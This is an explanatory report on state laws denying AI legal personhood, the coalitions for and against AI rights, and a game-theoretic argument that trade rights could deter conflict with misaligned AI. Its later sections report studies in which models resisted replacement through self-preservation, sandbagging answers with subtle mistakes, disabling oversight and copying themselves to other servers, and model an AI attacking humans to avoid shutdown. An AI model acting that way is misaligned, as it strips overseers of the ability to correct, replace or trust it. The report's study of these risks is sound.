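Cody Maynard, the Republican sponsor in Oklahoma, gave a more practical reason, telling SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to act early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Two law professors in the same article shared his concern. Sital Kalantry of Seattle University said that making a self-driving car a legal person might keep a victim from holding its maker liable. Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami thought AI developers might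 argue that they were not responsible for what their systems did. European critics of "electronic persons" had raised much the same objection in 2018.

Under present law, a company cannot shift blame in this way because nobody can sue an AI system, so the bans guard against a legal change that nobody has yet made. A legislature could also prevent the problem by granting AI some rights while keeping its owner liable. Katherine Forrest, a former judge, told SAN that one legal person can own another, and that liability only sometimes passes up to the owner. A statute could specify when an AI's owner would be liable.

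The opposite problem is a harm for which nobody is clearly at fault. AI Frontiers gives the example of an advanced agent that commits a crime on its own initiative, when no human was negligent. The short laws in Idaho and Utah do nothing for the victim in that case. Ohio's bill, the longest, answers critics best on liability because it makes the owner or user responsible for the harm.

Child safety is the weakest of the three reasons. Michele Reneau, who sponsored the Tennessee bill in the House, referred to people who had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to chatbots, and according to her party's statement they included teenagers. These deaths are a serious reason to regulate chatbots, but a definition of "person" does not limit what a chatbot may tell a child, require a company to check a user's age or help a family win damages. Froomkin thought legislators would do more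 good by settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the two have different liability rules and people who have been harmed must now argue over which apply.

Reneau also mentioned AI chief executives and chatbots on election ballots. The new definition may help prevent either if the laws on company directors or candidates require a "person". The bill as originally filed would also have excluded AI from the definitions of "life" and "natural person", but FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted version mentions only "person".

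### What judges may recognise

AI systems already had no rights, so the four laws mainly restrict judges. How firmly each law does so depends on its wording.

Idaho placed its ban in the part of its code that governs the parties to civil lawsuits, so a judge there would have to reject an AI system named as a plaintiff. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is broader. It applies to courts, the legislature, local lawmaking bodies and agencies that make rules or decide cases. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person, so a Utah judge could not grant an AI system personhood by comparing it to a company.

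The definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee apply when a judge reads a statute, so a law that allows a "person" to own land or bring a claim does not cover AI. Neither definition expressly forbids a court to recognise a right that no statute covers, although a judge would probably take it as a sign of what the legislature wanted. State law also cannot control how federal courts read federal statutes, such as the Copyright Act, which was the basis for the decision in *Thaler*.

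Even without the bans, few judges were likely to recognise AI personhood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions, which found little support among judges for extending legal personhood to new kinds of entity, whatever the circumstances.

The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an animal advocacy group that had gone to court for the chimpanzees Kiko and Tommy, sued in January 2025 to overturn Utah's law. It argued that the legislature had violated the separation of powers and that the law's vague wording cast doubt on the personhood of corporations. Unlike Idaho's statute, Utah's has no clause to protect companies, and it bars personhood for any "inanimate object". A court would be very unlikely to conclude that Utah had accidentally abolished corporate personhood, but the omission shows that legislators gave little attention to the non-human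 persons they already relied on.

A trial court dismissed the suit in May 2025, finding that it was not a dispute the court could decide, so the court did not rule on whether the ban was constitutional. The Regulatory Review described the case as still pending in 2026, possibly because of an appeal.

### Are the bans premature?

*Denying Personhood to AI* (May 2026), by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, examines the bills. Alexander and Caviola then argued against the bans in AI Frontiers. They don't think today's language models should have legal personhood, but they are concerned with future agents that pursue their own goals. Such an agent would need money or computing power, so the threat of losing them might give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it was conscious. They admit that nobody knows if this would work, and argue that a broad ban could prevent states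 from finding out.

They also accept that AI personhood could be dangerous, since a powerful system might use property and contracts to build up wealth at everyone else's expense, and companies might use AI persons to avoid responsibility. But they think narrow laws would deal with these risks better. A state could ban AI from voting, marrying humans or holding bank accounts without ruling out other rights.

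Rost objects in The Regulatory Review that the bans have no end date. He proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. The United Kingdom did something similar for animals when it set up a committee to advise Parliament on sentience as the science develops. Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But he points out that the AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He adds that the bills would apply to those later systems without reassessment.

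Rost also fears that the laws will discourage research. He compares them to a 1996 law in which Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to use its funds to promote gun control. The ban did not cover research, but federal funding for research on gun violence fell by 96%. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly concedes, because exclusion bills do not restrict research funding. State legislatures also have much less influence over AI research than Congress had over a federal agency.

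Sponsors argue instead for acting early. Pody wanted to set the boundary "while AI is still in its infancy", and Maynard thought it critical to "get out in front". The gradual growth of corporate rights gives their argument some support, since legislators might reasonably prefer refusing rights at the start to withdrawing them once people depend on them.

A later legislature can repeal these laws by an ordinary majority, so critics exaggerate when they describe them as permanent. This is true even of Utah's statute, which names the legislature among the bodies it restricts. Repeal would be politically difficult, however, because someone would have to introduce it and its supporters would be accused of siding with machines against people. An expiry date would shift the burden to the ban's supporters, who would have to act to keep it from lapsing.

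A mistaken ban on personhood would probably be easier to correct than a mistaken grant. If a state let AI systems own property and then changed its mind, it would have to deal with their assets, their contracts and the humans who had done business with them. Repealing a ban would disturb nobody's existing rights. This is a good reason for caution about personhood, but it does not justify the declarations of non-sentience in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin. States can keep companies liable and stop AI from owning property without these declarations, which would make it harder to protect any future system that could suffer.

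## Who would support or oppose a bill granting AI rights?

No legislator in any country is known to have sponsored a bill that would give AI systems rights. The closest attempt was a 2017 resolution on "electronic persons", in which the European Parliament only asked the Commission to consider a new legal status. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was about protecting people from AI, despite its title.

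A legislator who proposed the first AI rights bill would have few allies. Most researchers who take AI rights seriously want more study before anyone passes a law, and the users who care most about their chatbots are barely organised politically. The likely opponents include the Catholic Church, conservative family-policy groups, consumer advocates and several well-known AI safety campaigners. Many fear that companies would use AI rights to avoid paying for harm their systems cause. AI companies might welcome a law that made their systems liable, but they could lose money if the systems could own property or refuse to work.

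### Campaigners and devoted users

The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) is a small non-profit in Houston. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it in December 2024 after conversations with a chatbot he called Maya, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to eWeek's *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*, the group wants humans and AI to become "equal partners in shaping our shared destiny". It also wants to protect AI systems from "deletion, denial and forced obedience", according to a Guardian interview excerpted in Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?*. UFAIR thinks someone should keep watch in case an AI system is conscious, though it does not claim that all of them are.

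Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reported three humans and seven AI systems in UFAIR, while eWeek reported three humans and nine AI systems in its leadership. The AI members give the group little extra influence over a legislature because they cannot vote or donate money, and legislators would reasonably suspect that their opinions came from Samadi's prompts. The group's entry in Stanford CodeX's legal technology directory, *United Foundation for AI Rights*, gives no funding figure.

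Nobody from UFAIR or any other AI-rights group appears on the witness list for Ohio's exclusion bill, House Bill 469, although the bill gave supporters of AI rights an obvious occasion to organise. The list, in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025), has six names from three hearings in October and November 2025. Three witnesses supported the bill, two registered as interested parties, and the only opponent represented TechNet, a technology trade group. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the exclusion bills, found "virtually no organized opposition" to them in any state.

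Users attached to a particular chatbot far outnumber UFAIR's members. Their protests persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, but the company removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still several hundred thousand people, but they live in many countries, and few legislators would have more than a handful of them in a district. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 also had devoted users when the company prepared to retire it in January 2026. According to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, Anthropic attributed the model's appeal to its "distinctive character" and the care it expressed for the world.

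These users have mostly asked for access. A consumer law that required companies to give a year's notice before withdrawing a chatbot, or to license old models to someone else, would meet much of that demand without giving the chatbot any rights. Attached users might therefore prefer a consumer bill, which would also be easier to pass.

There may be more such users in future. *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, published by News From The States, cites a 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which 19% of about 1,000 American high-school students said they or someone they knew had had a romance with an AI. Many of these students will be able to vote by 2028. The share who had had one themselves was probably well below 19%, though, since several students may have been thinking of the same friend.

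### Researchers and lawyers

Researchers on AI welfare are the most knowledgeable potential supporters, but many would hesitate to support a bill now. Much of their work concerns how companies should treat AI systems that might be able to suffer. Someone can want companies to avoid causing such suffering without wanting the systems to make their own decisions. Similarly, laws against child abuse protect children without letting them sign contracts.

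Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, who criticised the exclusion bills in AI Frontiers, want a federal advisory committee, universities and think tanks to study AI legal status, and small trials to follow. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no strong position on AI personhood. A legislator could ask these researchers to testify against a ban, but they might be unwilling to testify for a grant of rights.

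Some lawyers and philosophers are more favourable to AI rights. The former federal judge Forrest (2024) argues in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* that American law has never had a single definition of a person. In a passage that Ehrett quotes, Forrest worries about telling an AI that seems able to think, and unhappy with its treatment, that it is "effectively chattel". *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) recommends "quasi-rights" for systems able to threaten or bargain with people, to reduce the risk of conflict. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for private-law rights is the most detailed. Both proposals concern systems more capable and independent than ordinary chatbots, so a supporter of either could consistently oppose a bill that covered every AI product on sale.

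Law professors and philosophers have influenced legislation before, usually when an organised group took up their ideas, but most of the organised groups in this debate oppose AI rights.

### Churches and family-policy conservatives

In a speech on 30 October 2026 (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*), Pope Leo XIV criticised proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, saying they might obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity". He was addressing a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body. Leo called machines tools, not persons, and quoted his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which denies that AI systems have experiences or feel joy or pain.

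The Pope's two objections would appeal to different people. Someone who thinks a future AI could suffer will reject the claim that machines have no experiences. The concern about responsibility would apply even to a conscious AI, and people of any religion or none can share it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who attended the speech, endorsed all of the speech's five main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). A bill that kept owners fully liable for their AI systems would address the concern about responsibility but not the claim about experience.

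Pope Leo had already warned about "overly affectionate" chatbots in January 2026, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. In the October speech, he did not ask legislatures to pass exclusion bills. Local Catholic bodies make their own decisions about legislation, and in 2023 North Dakota's Catholic Conference spoke against that state's exclusion bill. Still, about a fifth of American adults are Catholic, and a legislator who sponsored AI rights would have to defend to them a position that conflicts with the Pope's.

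American evangelicals took a similar position in 2019, when the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI. The statement rejected assigning human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency to technology. Its signatories could accept a narrow legal status for AI for business purposes, as they do for companies, but would probably oppose any bill that described an AI as having dignity.

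Family-policy conservatives add objections about human relationships. Ehrett, in the April 2026 report for the Institute for Family Studies, predicts four harmful effects of AI personhood:

- AI companies would become harder to sue.
- Developers would gain political power, partly by speaking on behalf of "helpless" AI systems that depend on their data centres.
- Relationships with AI would lose their stigma, so loneliness would grow and fewer people would start families.
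- People would increasingly judge human worth by intelligence, to the detriment of people with intellectual disabilities.

Some of these predictions fit certain rights better than others. Letting people marry chatbots might make chatbots more acceptable as romantic partners, but letting a software agent hold money in order to trade would do little to make them so. The concern about disability is strongest against laws that grant personhood to whatever passes a test of intelligence. It is weaker against a legal status granted for convenience, since nobody thinks a bank's legal personhood makes it worth more than a disabled person.

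Ehrett also objects to granting rights out of fear that powerful AI systems will punish people who refused. He argues that if AI is that dangerous, people should stop building it while they still control it. Conservatives who accept this reasoning would be unlikely to support AI rights even if a sponsor presented them as a safety measure. Their views matter because they have access to Republican policymakers. Ehrett was chief counsel to Senator Josh Hawley on the Senate Judiciary Committee and later chief of staff to a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

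Even so, he criticizes Ohio's exclusion bill. He argues that calling AI systems "nonsentient entities" suggests they could have been sentient, and that nobody needs a law to declare that hammers are not persons. He would rather have courts and legislatures apply product-liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods.

### Consumer advocates, labour and AI safety groups

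Consumer advocates have reached much the same conclusion as Ehrett. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, have written a model bill that treats chatbots as products, not people. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is based on it. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that a company could be liable for a user's injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-November.

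Consumer groups would have good reason to distrust a bill that reclassified chatbots from products to persons. The law usually treats the two as separate categories, so technology companies could argue that product-liability law no longer applied. Even if the sponsor kept developers fully liable, consumer groups would gain nothing from the bill, and they have their own legislation to promote.

AI rights could either help or hurt human workers. An AI system that could refuse work or demand payment would be more expensive to use, which might protect some human jobs. But recognising AI systems as workers could seem to confirm that they are legitimate replacements for people. No major trade union is known to have taken a position on AI rights. In *The Rank Hypocrisy of "AI Welfare"*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli attacks a Wired article on whether AI should be able to strike and join unions,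 calling it corporate propaganda against labour. By "hypocrisy" he means that Silicon Valley wants to give machines rights that it denies to workers. Critics of Sophia's Saudi citizenship made a similar complaint about women and migrants, and a sponsor of AI rights could expect to hear it from unions.

AI safety campaigners disagree about AI rights. Salib and Goldstein believe that some rights would reduce the danger from misaligned AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified in favour of Ohio's bill to ban AI personhood. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told the Ohio Capital Journal, in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), that the bill would prevent a company from deploying a harmful AI system and then blaming its "AI agent". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a prominent AI safety organisation, also co-wrote a paper against AI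 personhood, *The Rights Monster* (2026).

Another concern is that rights would make a dangerous AI harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, attribute this view to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. They reply that even human rights have limits, which American courts set by weighing one right against another and requiring fair procedures. They conclude that the law could therefore require an off-switch even for an AI with a right to continued existence, though permanently deleting it would be harder to justify. The AI's operators would have to save its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its current state, so that someone could restart it later.

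Their legal argument may be right, but it will not satisfy everyone who worries about control. An owner can now delete an AI system at any time and for any reason, whereas Alexander and Simon's scheme would require legal grounds for deletion and periodic or continuous safety reviews. Opponents could argue that these procedures might cause delay or go wrong in an emergency. The disagreement therefore depends on both whether an off-switch would be lawful and how quickly someone would have to act.

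### AI companies

Anthropic and Microsoft have taken very different public positions on the moral status of AI. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. In it, the company wrote that it was "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" (a being with moral status) and that the question was serious enough to justify caution. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic has let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations since August 2025, and in November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of models it had released publicly.

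These measures are voluntary, so Anthropic could cancel any of them, and Claude could not sue. The company is not known to have asked a legislature to give AI systems rights. Its position would make it a natural witness for a bill on AI welfare, but it might not support a law that would limit what it can do with its main product.

Suleyman opposes granting rights to AI systems. In a September essay carried by the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), he predicted that if AI systems convinced people that they could suffer, human advocates would lobby for them and create "a new axis of division" in politics. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) described AI systems as "internally hollow" and accused Anthropic of, in effect, training Claude to believe that it might be conscious and might deserve rights. He argued that an AI trained this way would act as if it were entitled to freedom and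 might be impossible to control.

The argument about training does not depend on whether AI is conscious, because a system trained on documents that describe it as a possible holder of rights could learn to demand them even if it felt nothing. But Anthropic also trains Claude to put a high priority on not undermining human oversight, which is meant to prevent the behaviour Suleyman fears. His essay would be more persuasive if it included evidence that models with this training resist correction more than others.

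In November 2026, Suleyman said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). This is less absolute than his September essay, though he can consistently believe that evidence would matter and that none exists. Both sides may have commercial motives. Microsoft sells AI to businesses as a tool, and customers may not want a tool with rights of its own. But a company can make its product seem more impressive by hinting that it might be conscious. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, told the Ohio Capital Journal that he expected AI companies to advertise how conscious their products appeared.

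A company's financial interest depends on which parts of legal personhood its AI would get. Suppose a hypothetical AI system earns its developer $1 million and causes an average of $200,000 in harm each year, and that it would bargain for 30% of its earnings if it could own property and refuse work.

| Legal rule | Developer keeps | AI keeps | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liable, AI owns nothing | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |
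| AI liable, AI owns nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| AI liable, AI owns property and can refuse work | $700,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The developer does best when the AI is liable but has no money, because the developer keeps all the earnings and the victims cannot collect damages from anyone. If the AI could own property, it could pay the victims, but the developer would give up part of the earnings. In this example, the developer would prefer full private-law rights to the present rules only if the AI's pay were less than the $200,000 in harm that the AI would cover. Companies with unusually dangerous systems would therefore gain the most, so consumer advocates have reason to be suspicious of any company that supports AI rights.

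The example assumes that victims can always recover their losses from the developer today. In practice, they may have to prove that someone was at fault. TechNet argued in Ohio that product-liability law already covers defective designs, while Scott said that it generally does not apply to software because software is not a physical object. The more easily a company can already avoid liability, the less it would gain from transferring that liability to an AI.

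So far, companies have shown more interest in limiting their own liability than in AI rights. TechNet told Ohio legislators that a bill banning AI personhood defined AI too broadly and that its liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. TechNet's reported objections did not concern the ban itself. *Married to the Wrong Idea* (2025), an article by the Consumer Choice Center, which favours lighter regulation, argued that the bill would obstruct innovation and might conflict with federal rules. A sponsor of an AI rights bill should not assume that either group would support it merely because the group opposed the Ohio bill.

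In 2024, parents sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to simulated characters, over the death of their teenager. The company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Ehrett describes the argument as close to a claim of AI personhood, but it would have protected the company from paying damages without benefiting the chatbot. Companies can seek speech protection for AI output without wanting the AI to have rights against them.

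### How companies, a river and an elephant fared

Business corporations gained legal rights with the help of people who expected to profit. In the early nineteenth century, most American investors who wanted to form a corporation had to persuade a state legislature to pass a special act. A corporation could hold property in its own name and outlast its founders, and limited liability increasingly protected its investors' personal wealth. States gradually passed general laws that let anyone who met certain conditions form a corporation. New York passed an early one for manufacturers in 1811.

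Shareholders benefit when a company gains rights because they own the company. But if an AI system owned property, its developer couldn't use anything the system kept for itself. Comparing AI systems to companies may therefore help persuade the public, as it did in Lima and colleagues' experiment, without attracting the kind of investors who lobbied for corporations.

In New Zealand, support for the Whanganui River's legal personhood came from Māori tribes along the river, who had contested the government's control of it since the 1870s, in petitions and later in court. Parliament recognised the river as a legal person in 2017, in a law that settled the tribes' claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. The settlement included NZ$80 million in compensation. The tribes and the government each choose one person to speak for the river.

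The tribes regard the river as an ancestor, so they cared about the river itself as well as their own losses. They also had a recognised legal grievance and a government that wanted to settle it. The law preserved existing private property rights, so fewer people had a reason to object. Supporters of AI rights have no comparable grievance to settle, and the companies that own AI systems would be the main ones to lose property.

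The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the New York courts to recognise the right to liberty of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, and order Happy's move to a sanctuary. In June 2022 the state's highest court refused by five votes to two. The majority held that habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, protects human beings. It also warned that a ruling for Happy could disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and said the legislature was better placed to decide such questions. The two dissenting judges thought the court could free Happy without settling the status of every other animal.

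No group of people stood to gain much materially from the release of Happy, the Bronx Zoo elephant, while farmers, researchers and zoos had reason to fear the precedent. The situation with AI is similar, except that the industry with the most at stake is much richer. Ehrett predicts that a campaign for AI rights would have far more money than the campaign for chimpanzees did. This is plausible only if those who control the money want AI to have rights. Their clearest incentive is to shift liability onto AI systems, and a legislature could remove that incentive by keeping developers liable.

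Other possible beneficiaries also have easier ways to get what they want. A business that needs an AI system's services can sign a contract with the developer, and a person injured by an AI system would be better off with a rule that always makes the developer pay. Current supporters of AI rights are motivated by sympathy or by fear of future systems, but no large group's income or property depends on these rights.

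### Congress after the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. During the campaign, candidates from both parties spoke about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Those concerns favour stricter rules for AI companies, and a sponsor of AI rights would have to explain why Congress should address the interests of machines before them.

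Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the election and those that favoured AI safety did well. It also concludes that AI did not seem to decide many races, so members of Congress may be unsure how much their voters care about it. The election result makes strong AI legislation more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The new majority may still reject the safety argument for rights, because safety campaigners themselves disagree about it.

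Democratic control removes some opponents from committee chairs, but it does not provide a sponsor. Consumer advocates and unions have influence with Democrats, while churches and family-policy groups have more with Republicans, and none of them has asked for AI rights. Kentucky's exclusion bill has a Democratic sponsor. For now, holding a committee hearing on AI consciousness would be less risky for members of either party than sponsoring a bill, because they could hear evidence without committing themselves to legislation.

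A proposal for private-law rights would probably begin in a state legislature rather than Congress, because states write most of the American law on contracts, property and personal injury. In Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, the sponsor would first have to persuade colleagues to repeal or amend an exclusion law.

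## What is the safety argument for AI rights?

Salib and Goldstein base the safety argument on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They contend that under present law, a misaligned AI and the humans who own it would each do best by attacking first. If the AI had private-law rights, both could gain more from years of trade than from attacking.

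The argument works only if trade has no foreseeable end and AI systems keep finding something worth buying from people. Salib and Goldstein believe the public would accept this argument more readily than an appeal to AI welfare, but they offer only indirect support.

### How a conflict could start

The systems they have in mind are misaligned, can plan around what others are likely to do, and are moderately powerful, meaning roughly as capable as people, within a wide margin. Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a fight.

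A company would have good reason to delete or retrain a misaligned AI system. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. A replacement with an 80% overlap would be much more valuable to the owner. Deletion or retraining would end the first system's pursuit of its old goals, so a system that foresaw this could try to prevent it, perhaps by copying itself to computers its owner did not control.

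The law would then support the owner, so the AI would face far more people than the company's staff. If it killed one chief executive to avoid a shutdown, many others would retaliate, so it would be safer for the AI to disempower humans altogether. People would also want a permanent victory, because a hostile AI that was only temporarily disabled could return. The company would get most of the benefit of shutting the system down, but everyone would share the danger of the AI's retaliation.

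Some models have resisted replacement in tests. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, and tried to copy themselves to other servers. Researchers designed these situations, so the studies show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

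### Why both sides would attack

The model has two players, humans and AI, and each chooses to attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

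If both sides ignore each other, they share 6,000. If only one attacks, the fighting destroys 1,000 and the attacker takes the remaining 5,000. If both attack, they are left with 2,000 between them.

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI should therefore attack whatever it expects humans to do. Humans face the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, even though both would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

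This result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If war were so destructive that a successful surprise attack earned only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace could last without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. They have therefore shown only that conflict could be the default.

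### Threats of punishment and a right not to be shut down

The usual way to prevent violence is to forbid it and punish offenders. Salib and Goldstein think this would fail to deter a misaligned AI. The AI owns nothing with which to pay a fine, and a threat to shut it down would add little because it already expects its owner to delete or retrain it.

They next consider a law against needlessly deleting an AI or changing its goals. Under this law, humans could still "exploit" the system by keeping it at work on their own projects, and the AI could either obey or attack.

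| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The law transfers 1,500 to an obedient AI, which would have received nothing if humans had attacked it. An exploited AI now does better by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000), and humans do better by exploiting an obedient AI (3,500) than by ignoring it (3,000). Neither side gains by changing course, so the arrangement is stable. Oddly, it is safe only while humans exploit the AI, because if they became kinder and left it alone, it could earn 5,000 by attacking them.

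A small change in the payoffs can make this peace impossible. The AI must receive more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. In the first table, a one-sided attack left 5,000. If the attack left only 3,999, the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer could satisfy both.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would trust such a law. Humans lose whatever the right gives the AI, so they would always be tempted to repeal the law. The temptation would grow if they expected AI to become stronger, since AI would be easier to defeat now than later. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

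### How trade changes the payoffs

A sale between strangers can also be a prisoner's dilemma. If one side delivers or pays first, the other can keep both the goods and the money. Salib and Goldstein use the payoffs below, with the buyer's listed first.

| What happens | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
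| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Neither performs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Without a contract, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so no sale takes place and each gets a payoff of 1. A contract lets the victim sue. After damages and legal costs, the cheater gets 2, less than the 3 from an honest sale, so both sides prefer to keep the contract and rarely need to go to court.

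Humans and AI could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. They could, however, make ordinary deals that courts could enforce and that would leave both sides better off, such as trading computing time for medical research. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue anyone who robbed or damaged it.

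One deal is worth only 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can go on:

1,667 × 3 = 5,001

After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than it could have won by attacking. The large game now looks like this, again with the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
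| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | Over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

With rights, an AI that expects humans to trade should trade too, but one that expects them to attack should still attack first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. In this model, rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because each side also has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think a law would help build that trust by showing in advance that humans intended to trade.

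They cite research on people to support the link between trade and peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war also find that countries that depend on each other economically fight less. This evidence is encouraging, but trade with AI differs from trade between people because no human group can copy its members in minutes or expect to become many times more capable within a few years.

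### Could trade last long enough?

The 1,667 deals count equally in this sum, however far in the future they are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose each deal is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before. Even an endless series would then be worth only:

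3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

This is less than the 5,000 from attacking, so no number of deals would be enough. With these payoffs, the discount has to stay below 0.06% per deal. That is a discount of about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, but only about 0.7% a year if they trade monthly. Fear of an attack would have the same effect as a discount, because each side would value later deals less if they might never happen. Larger or growing gains from each deal would make peace easier to sustain.

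The model may also understate the risk of late betrayal. It assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total whenever it attacks, as though it lost everything it had earned from trade. A real AI might keep those earnings. It would then compare an attack only with the trade still to come, however long it had dealt honestly. With 1,000 deals left, worth 3,000 in total, it would gain more by attacking for 5,000.

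Daniel Filan raised a related objection with Salib in episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Developers can probably improve AI faster than people can improve themselves, so both sides might foresee a time when AI could take everything at little risk. Humans would want to attack before then, and the AI would want to attack before the humans did, so war could begin at once.

Salib accepted the logic and said people should be "medium worried" about it. He agreed that everyone would fight now if they could predict when war would come, but argued that countries usually behave as if trade can continue indefinitely. For example, the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources by force, but it buys Guatemalan coffee because even an easy war has costs. The example is weaker than it seems because American voters, allies and laws also restrain the government, and a misaligned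 AI might face none of these restraints.

### Would AI still need people?

An AI might at first trade with humans for land, energy or computers. Once it had bought what it wanted of these, only human labor could give it a reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually become better than humans at every useful task, but they think it might still hire humans.

They explain this with comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can pay to hire someone for a task even if you are better at it. Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice would lose $500 of legal work by doing the taxes herself, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

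An AI could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants above all to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but controlling the repair robots would take computing power away from finding primes. It might prefer to have people do the repairs in exchange for something else, perhaps the formula for a vaccine.

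This works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by employing people. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would do the work itself and would have a motive to seize the world's power supply. Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal would fail in that case.

Filan pointed out that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Explaining a complicated task to a human might also be so hard that an AI would not find hiring one worthwhile. Salib agreed that both could happen and wanted economists to study when they would. This matters a great deal to the safety argument, because people whom an AI pays less than the cost of food would benefit little from the peace.

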